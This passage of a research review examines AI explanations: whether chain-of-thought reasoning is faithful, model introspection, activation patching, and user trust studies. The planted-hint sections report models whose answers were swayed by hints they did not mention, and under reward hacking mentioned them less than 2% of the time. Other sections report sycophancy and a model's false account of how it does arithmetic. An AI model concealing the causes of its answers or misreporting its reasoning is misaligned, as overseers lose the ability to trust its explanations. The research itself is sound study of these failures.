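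Karimi defends the assumption by considering causal graphs that fit the same data equally well. Two such graphs must differ in the direction of at least one arrow, and interventions can reveal which is right. This is a good reason to ask about interventions as well as correlations, but it doesn't apply to Nora's two models, because they have the same graph.

The proof also doesn't separate questions about the program from questions about the world. It assumes that without causal knowledge, a hidden common cause could mislead us about how a program turns inputs into outputs. This is a serious problem if we have only records of past decisions, but anyone who can run the program can set its inputs and see what happens, as Janzing and colleagues point out. The engineers who built a neural network already have every equation in it. By Karimi's sufficiency theorem, they should have complete answers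 to the questions about how it works, yet they often can't explain what it does. Karimi acknowledges that people can't follow billions of small computations and need a simpler, higher-level causal model. So the engineers mainly lack a good selection from the complete explanation, and the theorems don't show how to make one.

One objection Karimi considers is that the theorems are tautologies. He replies that they define an ideal, just as statisticians define the best possible classifier and use it as a standard, though they rarely have access to it. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it means giving up the idea that the theorems provide independent evidence for the thesis.

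Another objection is that Karimi replaces one hard problem with another. Finding a causal model from data is difficult when there are hidden causes, many variables or several graphs that fit equally well. He answers that facing this problem openly is better than continuing to invent methods that nobody can properly evaluate. He recommends approximate models that users can help correct.

Critics also doubt that structural causal models capture how people think. People understand collisions in terms of objects and forces. They also ask questions that are hard to express with a fixed set of variables, such as what would have happened if a reasonable person had acted differently. Karimi thinks models with several levels of detail might help, but he regards the question as open. He also accepts that other mathematical frameworks for causation could serve some of the same purposes.

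His most important concession is that correlations may be enough for finding patterns, biases or anomalies, and that how much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on its purpose. Nora needs only the rule and the figures the bank used to check whether it applied the rule correctly, but she also needs to know how her savings would change with her salary if she wants to plan her next application.

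## Language models' explanations of their own answers

The bank's program couldn't tell Nora why it refused her a loan, but a language model can reply in fluent prose when asked why it gave an answer. Many models also write a *chain of thought*, reasoning that comes before the answer and seems to show how the model reached it. An explanation is *faithful* if it names what actually produced the output. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out that people may find a model's explanation convincing even if it isn't faithful. Models learn from human writing what good reasons look like, so they could write plausible reasons for almost any answer.

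### Planted hints

Researchers usually don't know what caused a particular answer, so they introduce a cause themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such hints could change models' answers without ever being mentioned in their reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

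Young repeated the test with 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. Some hints claimed that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong option, others that the model had chosen it before, and others that someone had found it by breaking into the answer key. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was largely unrelated to model size. The rate was 79.4% for the stolen answer key, 53.9% for the professor's opinion and 35.5% for the model's supposed earlier choice.

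These percentages depend heavily on the method. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint, but when Young instead used a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models, the overall figure rose to 82.6%. Because Young's hints were more explicit, DeepSeek-R1's score of 74.8% in Young's test doesn't show that models have improved since 2025. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also points out that a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Young used a randomness setting of zero but ran each version of a question only once, so a few of the changed answers may have had nothing to do with the hint.

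Most users read only the final answer, which mentions hints much less often than the chain of thought does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. In 55.4% of them, only the chain of thought mentioned the hint, and in 11.8% neither the chain of thought nor the final answer did, so the final answer omitted the hint about two-thirds of the time.

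Reasoning that leaves out a hint may still contain real causes of a model's answer. A hint that a professor favors option C might lead the model to write arguments for C, and those arguments might then lead it to answer C. But if a user asks why the model chose C rather than the option it would otherwise have chosen, the hint explains the difference.

Training can make models mention hints more often. *CRoS* (2026) compares two training methods on a question accompanied by hidden data containing a wrong answer marked as peer-reviewed. Both models answered correctly without this hint and switched to the wrong answer with it. Only the model trained with the new method mentioned the hint, which made its explanation more faithful, although its answer was still wrong.

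### Causes that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for the causes of odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, where researchers don't know the cause in advance as they do with planted hints. In one case, a user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a whole number from 0 to one less than "max" and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for instance as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had caused most of the errors.

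"It was misled by the names" answers the kind of what-if question Woodward requires, because it lets a reader predict what renaming the parameters will do. Karvonen and colleagues judge explanations by how well they help someone predict the effects of such edits. They gave a strong model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Adding the output of three tools for reading a network's internal activity did not improve the model's predictions. The output usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For one tool, which describes internal activity in plain language, the output contained an explicit causal claim for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

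The researchers also trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did. This result gives no evidence that the models had special access to the causes of their answers. Nisbett and Wilson reached a similar conclusion about people.

A model's explanations of its answers can be informative even if it has no special access to its own workings. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that the faithfulness of such explanations varied too much between models and tasks for them to be trusted in general. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that reading a model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour on related questions, raising their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. With the best explanations, they corrected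 about a third of their wrong predictions.

### What models can report about themselves

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that one path estimated the total while a parallel path used the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ends in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That method is correct, but the model hadn't used it. Models learn to describe addition from texts that explain it, and that process doesn't ensure that the description matches how they add.

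Models sometimes report their internal states correctly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this by adding a pattern to a model's network activity and asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. To obtain a pattern for "all caps", Lindsey recorded the network's activity while it processed text in capital letters and subtracted its activity for a control text. When this pattern was added, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed a thought that seemed to be about loudness or shouting. At the best strength and location, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that their false alarm rate was about 0%.

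Lindsey counts a model's report as introspective only if it is accurate and depends causally on the state it describes. The state must also influence the report internally, because a model could otherwise infer its state by reading what it has already written. Finally, the model must register the state before putting it into words. A model whose activity has been pushed towards the word "love" might write "I am thinking about love" just because that word has become more likely. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that the models meet this last condition.

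Critics worry about *causal bypassing*, in which the injection produces a correct report by a route that doesn't go through the state itself. Later experiments at least rule out clues in the text as the source of correct reports. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept during the first part of a conversation and stopped before asking about it. The transcript was the same with or without the injection, but some of the model's responses still carried information about the concept. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also keeps the visible text fixed while changing the hidden activity. The wording of the prompt also affects results. In one case described in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, telling a model how introspection might work raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%.

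A model can notice an internal state without knowing what caused its answer, as another of Lindsey's experiments shows. When Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply and asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept "bread" into the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intentional. This second answer depended on a real internal state, as a grounded report should, but it was wrong about why the word was there.

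### Swapping activations

Researchers can find internal causes more directly by intervening on the network. As Karimi points out, a neural network is itself a structural causal model. In *activation patching*, researchers run the network on one input and record the activations, or output values, of some of its neurons. They then run it on a second input, overwrite the same neurons with the recorded values, and see whether the answer changes.

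Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked small language models who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz recorded the values of 12 neurons while a model answered who the main character is (Simba), then copied them into the same model as it answered the longer question. Its answer changed from the correct "Scar" to "Simba". Across similar two-step questions, the swap made the reply begin with the answer to the first step in 9 of 11 cases for each of two models and in 8 of 10 for a third. Swapping 12 random neurons never had this effect.

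An intervention can show that neurons matter without showing what they do. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities, which cut its preference for the correct answer by 27%. Replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions made almost no difference, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The answer depends on these neurons, as a forest fire depends on oxygen, but they don't explain why the answer is Paris rather than Stockholm.

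*Causal abstraction*, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed in the early 2020s, tests an account of the whole calculation. It could test the two-path account of addition as follows:

1. Write the account as a small causal model. Let R be the rough total and D the last digit, and let the answer be the number closest to R that ends in D. For 36 + 59, R might be 92 and D is 5, so the answer is 95.
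2. Propose a mapping from each variable to a group of neurons.
3. Choose a second sum, such as 22 + 41, for which D is 3.
4. In the small model, keep R at 92 and set D to 3. The answer becomes 93.
5. Run the network on 36 + 59, but overwrite the neurons mapped to D with the values they have for 22 + 41.
6. Check whether the network also answers 93, then repeat this for other sums and for R.

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps on which the small model and the network agree. Finding neurons from which a researcher could read off the last digit isn't enough, because the network may not use them, just as Nora's arrival didn't depend on the departure board.

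The result of a single swap can fit more than one account. The schoolbook method also has a last digit, so it predicts 93 as well. But the schoolbook account also implies that some neurons represent the carried 1. Overwriting them with their values from 22 + 41, where nothing is carried, should then change the answer to 85. The two-path account has no variable for the carry, so it does not make this prediction. Researchers who use such differences to choose between accounts make an inference to the best explanation.

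### Several accounts of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like these rule out all but one account. They used networks small enough that they could search very large numbers of possible accounts. One network had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. Several algorithms compute this. One checks for "at least one but not both", and another checks for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers tested two algorithms, and the network matched both perfectly. In total, they found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.

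Méloux and colleagues also searched for *circuits*, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers study circuits because describing features one at a time doesn't show how they work together. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 possible interpretations of what its neurons computed, giving more than 45,000 accounts in all. Preferring the account with the fewest parts still left more than one. Larger networks allowed more accounts, and networks that had learned several tasks at once allowed fewer.

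Language models are too large for a search like this, but they have the same problem. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In the Lion King example, swapping as few as four neurons was enough to change one model's preferred answer. For some questions, swapping the whole group changed the preferred answer. In 3 of 10 such questions for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Yavuz also describes a 2026 conference paper that found differently structured circuits for the same task in large language models. In one of these circuits, no single connection was essential.

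Some of these alternatives may be compatible, since two groups of neurons can each be enough to produce an effect, like the two arsonists' matches. But many of the accounts that Méloux and colleagues found do conflict, because they attribute different intermediate steps to the same calculation. Van Fraassen worried that none of the available hypotheses might be true, but here the problem is that too many pass the test. Any of them may be enough for predicting or controlling the network, but finding out how it reached its answer requires a stricter test. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a justification for whatever parts of the network an account leaves out. The two-path account of addition could also have rivals that nobody has tried, although this wouldn't make the model's own description correct.

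### Choosing explanations of events

Models also have to explain events in the world. A common test, which Chandra Bhagavatula and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives the beginning and end of a short story and two hypotheses about what happened in between. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The correct hypothesis is that his phone rang during a performance, rather than that he jumped up in front of everyone.

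In *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), the best models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, chose correctly 87.2% of the time, compared with 91.4% for people. Models did better than people in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026), where 120 people averaged 78.8% and eight models scored between 82.5% and 89.4%. Arthur used a different selection of stories and asked people to answer as quickly as they could without losing accuracy, which may have lowered their scores. Models and people seem to be about equally good, at least on short stories.

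Arthur also compared how long people took on each story with how much text the models wrote before answering. After adjusting for story length, the correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.55. Models and people also tended to make the same mistakes. People chose correctly 82.5% of the time on stories that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. These results show that models and people find the same stories hard, though they may solve them differently. Some of the stories that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong may be ambiguous, since people did no better than guessing on them.

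The models in the survey by Salimi and colleagues did worse on longer mysteries. On one set of detective puzzles, GPT-5.4 solved 42.9%, compared with 47% for the average person and over 80% for the best human solvers. On a set of murder stories, the best model scored 68.0% and people scored 92.1%. The models were also worse at thinking of hypotheses (Peirce's kind of inference) than at choosing between them (Harman's kind). When GPT-5.4 ranked a given list of diseases, the correct diagnosis was among its top three in 98.7% of cases. This fell to 63.0% when it had to come up with the diagnoses itself. The survey covers research only up to February 2026, so newer models may do better.

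Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, deny that models reason abductively. They argue that models continue text according to learned associations, and that the results look like abduction because people's explanations are in the training data. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues instead that imitating the steps of human reasoning can produce new information and so counts as reasoning. Test scores can't settle this, because whether a model compares hypotheses by how well they explain the evidence depends on what causes its choice internally. Researchers could look for neurons that represent how well each hypothesis fits a story, and check whether swapping their values changes which hypothesis the model chooses. They couldn't infer the result just from knowing that the model was trained to predict text.

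### Lovely or likely?

Developers often train models by having people compare replies and then making the preferred kind more likely. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, claims that models are therefore optimized for lovely explanations rather than likely ones. This is plausible, since a rater can see at once whether an explanation is clear and satisfying but may have no way to check whether it is true. The effects of irrelevant neuroscience and of length on people's ratings also give the claim some support.

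Chacón Sartori's experiments don't test this claim, however, because they didn't compare models with and without approval training. They examined how models improved computer programs and tuned the settings of learning systems. When the real causes were hard to observe, the models' changes often worked although their explanations were wrong, but when the causes were easy to observe, the explanations were often right and the changes failed. The explanations were coherent in both cases, so coherence was a poor sign of success. The correct explanations in the second case also suggest that models don't simply ignore what is likely.

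Other evidence is also indirect. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that five assistants trained on human approval tended to shift towards answers that users suggested. This shows a preference for agreeing with people, which does not necessarily make an explanation lovelier. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that models judging sources responded to how a study presented its methods, but hardly at all to whether its statistics were possible. Letting the models reason first did not help. This resembles a preference for lovely explanations, but the models could have learned it from the texts they were first trained on, before any approval training.

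Arthur notes that developers train reasoning models partly on tasks whose answers a computer can check. This rewards correct answers, but not necessarily correct explanations. Young reports that when Anthropic's researchers used rewards that led models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Researchers could test Chacón Sartori's claim directly by training one copy of a model on human approval and another on correct answers. They could then give both copies problems like the alien Treda's, with the pair of diseases more probable than the single one. If the copy trained on approval chose the single disease more often than the other copy, that would support the claim.

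## What people do with explanations from AI systems

A faithful explanation may still not help the person who receives it. Since Miller's survey, researchers have tested many kinds of AI explanation on users, with mixed results.

### From human explanation to design advice

Miller's four findings about human explanation lead to fairly specific advice for the lender whose program refused Nora a loan:

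1. *People ask contrastive questions.* Nora probably wants to know why the program refused her rather than approving her. The lender should tell her what separates her application from an approved one, and can leave out everything the two have in common.
2. *People select causes.* They rarely expect a complete explanation, so the lender should mention one or two factors, such as her low balance, even if the program uses hundreds.
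3. *People care more about causes than about probabilities.* "Three in ten applicants like you default" is unsatisfying unless the lender also says why such applicants default.
4. *People explain things in conversation.* They take into account what the listener already believes. The lender should skip what Nora knows, such as her salary, and let her ask further questions.

Miller also points out that people's selection of causes is biased, and argues that designers can use these biases to improve how people interact with AI. This is risky because the findings describe the explanations that people give and accept, and someone who finds an explanation satisfying may be no better at judging whether the system is right. Much of the interest in explainable AI came from evidence that people weren't using AI systems because they didn't trust them. An explanation that makes people trust every output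 solves that problem but does harm whenever the output is wrong.

### Liking an explanation and learning from it

In 2023 Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne tested explanations of a program that judged whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit. Participants read either counterfactual explanations, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk less, or causal ones, such as that he was over the limit because he had drunk a lot. People rated the counterfactual explanations more highly. Both kinds improved people's predictions of the program's decisions by similar amounts, but counterfactual explanations brought participants' own decisions about driving closer to the program's recommendations.

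A defender of Miller can reply that both kinds of explanation worked, so designers should measure understanding separately from satisfaction but have no reason to stop explaining. This is a good reply if users want to understand or predict a program. But users deciding whether to act on an output need to know whether it is right, and knowing what produced it may not tell them. For example, someone who learns that a program labelled an animal "spider" because it counted eight legs still has to look at the picture to see whether there are eight.

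### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that recommendations from an AI system improved people's decisions, but that adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes other studies in which explanations did make people more accurate, and concludes that the results conflict.

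Language models have made the question more pressing, because they usually explain their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a team that included Lombrozo, gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions each. Every question came with an answer from a language model that the researchers called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. These are the percentages of cases in which participants gave the same answer as Theta:

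| Theta's answer came with | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Participants agreed more with wrong answers from the start because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while links alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. On a seven-point scale, explanations raised participants' ratings of how well Theta had justified its answer from 2.6 to 5.5 when the answer was right, and from 2.8 to 5.5 when it was wrong.

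People may also misunderstand what these explanations are about. Theta's explanations gave reasons to think an answer was correct, but those reasons were not necessarily what led the model to it. In a preliminary study, nine of 16 participants took at least some of ChatGPT's explanations as a fairly faithful account of how it had reached its answers.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) studied people who could not verify a language model's answers. Showing them the model's reasoning, or an explanation written after the answer, made them more likely to accept answers, whether or not they were correct. Only one format in the study, called "dual explanation", made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

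### When checking is easy

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people often accept wrong advice because checking it doesn't seem worth the effort. If so, explanations should help when they make checking easier.

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with Theta in 70% of these cases, compared with 83% when the explanation for a wrong answer was consistent. The researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for some of this gap.

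Links take more effort to check, and participants opened them only about a quarter of the time. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link gave the right answer in 37% of cases, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People who open links may be more careful in general, though.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence easier to reach by letting participants open two documents per claim in the same window, with one click each. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims, one of which was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. A language model predicted whether each claim was true, and participants could open the documents before choosing either to use the prediction or to do more research. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim. They used 73% of the correct predictions and 36% of the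 wrong ones.

One group also received the model's reasons for its verdict, another was told why the model was certain or uncertain, and a third received no real explanation. The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used correct or wrong predictions, although people rated them as more helpful (3.9 and 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3 in the third group). The explanations did replace some checking, as 57% and 55% of the people who received them opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who didn't. Every group had the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much the documents improved people's decisions.

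Explanations had a much larger effect in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test. Participants who saw only a model's prediction answered 48.5% of questions correctly. With explanations written by a language model, participants answered 72.5% correctly, well above the 60% the model achieved alone. Explanations by human experts helped less (55.5%), and the model's predicted probabilities didn't help (47.0%), which fits Miller's third finding. When the prediction was wrong, even people with the model's explanations recovered from the error less than half the time. The benefit may be large partly because readers can check an argument about an LSAT question against the question itself.

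### Hypotheses about the machine and about the world

Some researchers want users to do more of the explaining. Hoffman and colleagues criticise systems that "spoon feed" explanations to users, because they regard explanation as an activity rather than a property of statements or images. They divide Peirce's abduction into five steps: noticing something surprising, thinking of possible explanations, judging how plausible these are, settling on one, and continuing to test it.

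Users could apply these steps to the program that sorts pictures of arthropods. Someone surprised to see it label a beetle "spider" might suspect that it counts feelers as legs, and then paint out the feelers to see whether the label changes. Hoffman and colleagues recommend tools that help users discover when and why a system fails, and share what they find.

They report no trial of such a tool. The experiments on self-explanation give it some indirect support, but people who look for explanations also tend to overlook exceptions to a pattern. If a system is usually right, its failures are such exceptions.

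Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, also starts from Peirce but differs on what AI should help people explain. A doctor who uses a diagnostic program has to explain the patient's symptoms, and may also want to explain the program's output. Most explainable AI helps explain the output. Miller thinks a program should help the doctor explain the symptoms, and proposes *evaluative AI*, which gives evidence for and against each hypothesis without necessarily recommending one.

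Miller sketches such a program, which covers seven possible diagnoses of a mark on the skin and highlights the three most likely. If a doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the program lists the mark's colour and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the itching and irregular shape as evidence against it. The doctor can then look at the other diagnoses before deciding. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of skin cancer.

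Miller argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one hypothesis, and that a contrastive explanation can make this worse. If the explanation gives only reasons for the recommended diagnosis and against the others, it works as persuasion. Miller proposes evaluative AI only for important decisions that people make fairly rarely, since it will probably take more effort, and admits that people may ignore the evidence just as they ignore explanations.

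In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred a friend who tells them what to do and why over one who just assesses the ideas they already have. But this again only shows what people like. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before they saw a recommendation, for example by having them decide first. With these designs, people accepted slightly fewer wrong recommendations, but they liked these designs least.

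### Evidence without a recommendation

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested evaluative AI on house prices. A user of their tool

1. reads six facts about a house, including its age, location and quality of construction;
2. looks at one hypothesis, such as "low price", and sees how strongly each fact counts for or against it;
3. does the same for "medium price" and "high price";
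4. divides 100 points among the three prices according to how likely each seems.

The tool calculates the strength of each fact as a *weight of evidence*:

weight = log [P(fact | hypothesis) / P(fact | the hypothesis is false)].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Adding the weight to the logarithm of the old odds gives the logarithm of the new odds, which is Bayes' rule in another form. For example, the alert on Sam's phone has a weight of log (0.9 / 0.3) = log 3. It turns odds of 1:1 into 3:1, a probability of 0.75, as before.

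In the trial, 302 people judged 12 houses each. One group saw the price the program recommended and the evidence about it. Another saw the same evidence but wasn't told which price it was about. The third used the evaluative tool. The program was wrong about half the houses. A lower Brier score means better judgements.

| | Recommendation with evidence | Evidence with the price hidden | Evaluative tool |
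|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the program when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the program when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The evaluative tool led to better judgements than either alternative, and all three groups took about 18 minutes. But a program that is wrong half the time favours any design that makes people rely on it less. Compared with the recommendation, the tool prevented about 21 errors for every 100 wrong outputs and added about 7 for every 100 right ones. If people behaved the same way with a program that was right three-quarters of the time, these effects would roughly cancel out:

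25 × 0.21 ≈ 75 × 0.07 ≈ 5.

With a program more accurate than that, the recommendation would do better.

The tool also can't protect people from misleading evidence. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price and some counted strongly against a high one. All the participants chose the medium price, but the true price was high.

In a second trial, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) asked 375 people in Germany how likely each of four strangers was to earn more than the median income. The average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.17 for people who saw only a recommendation, 0.20 for people without any help, and 0.23 for people who could open evidence for and against. These differences were not statistically significant. Only 63% of the people who could open evidence did so in every round.

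Kornowicz's program was right about 15 of the 20 people in the sample, close to the accuracy at which the two designs should do equally well. This may partly explain why evaluative AI showed no benefit. The tasks also differed in other ways. For example, participants had 20 facts to consider instead of six.

Two designs can lead to equally accurate decisions but different kinds of error. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, and calculated

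sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)].

H is the share of real themes that a person accepts, and F is the share of false ones. Z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose one person accepts 69% of real themes and 16% of false ones, while another accepts 84% and 31%. Both have a sensitivity of 1.5, and if half the themes are real, both are right about 77% of the time. But the first person has a threshold of 0.25 and the second has one of −0.25, so the second person needs less evidence to accept a theme.

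All the groups in the experiment were about equally accurate. Compared with no help, a recommendation alone lowered people's thresholds by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered them by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation lowered them by 0.09, which was not statistically significant. People took 48.5 seconds per decision with evidence alone, compared with 28.9 seconds with a recommendation alone.

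This fits Miller's view that recommendations change how people weigh evidence. However, the difference of 0.10 between the plain recommendation and the evidence alone is small given the uncertainty in both figures. People without help also tended to reject real themes, so a lower threshold wasn't necessarily worse in this task. A lower threshold would matter more in forensic analysis, where it might lead analysts to accuse more innocent people.

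*PaperTrail* (2026) describes a similar trade-off with language models. Withholding direct answers led people to accept fewer wrong answers, but it often took them more time and didn't reliably help them rely on the model when they should.

### Which advice the experiments support

Celar and Byrne's results support the advice to give causes, at least to people who want to predict what a system will do. For people who want to know whether its output is right, the better-supported advice is to give evidence they can easily check, even if that evidence played no part in producing the output.

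The advice about selection has had little direct testing. None of these experiments varied how many causes an explanation mentioned. Most showed people a fixed response, so they provide little evidence about explanation as conversation. Letting users weigh hypotheses improved decisions only in the trial with house prices, where the program was wrong half the time.

Most of this evidence comes from people with no special knowledge of the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI and found that 20 used laypeople or crowd workers. About a third used a simulated AI system. Doctors, the intended users in Miller's sketch, may use explanations differently. Benk and Miller found that people who knew more about the task lowered their thresholds just as much, but the participants in that study were laypeople too.
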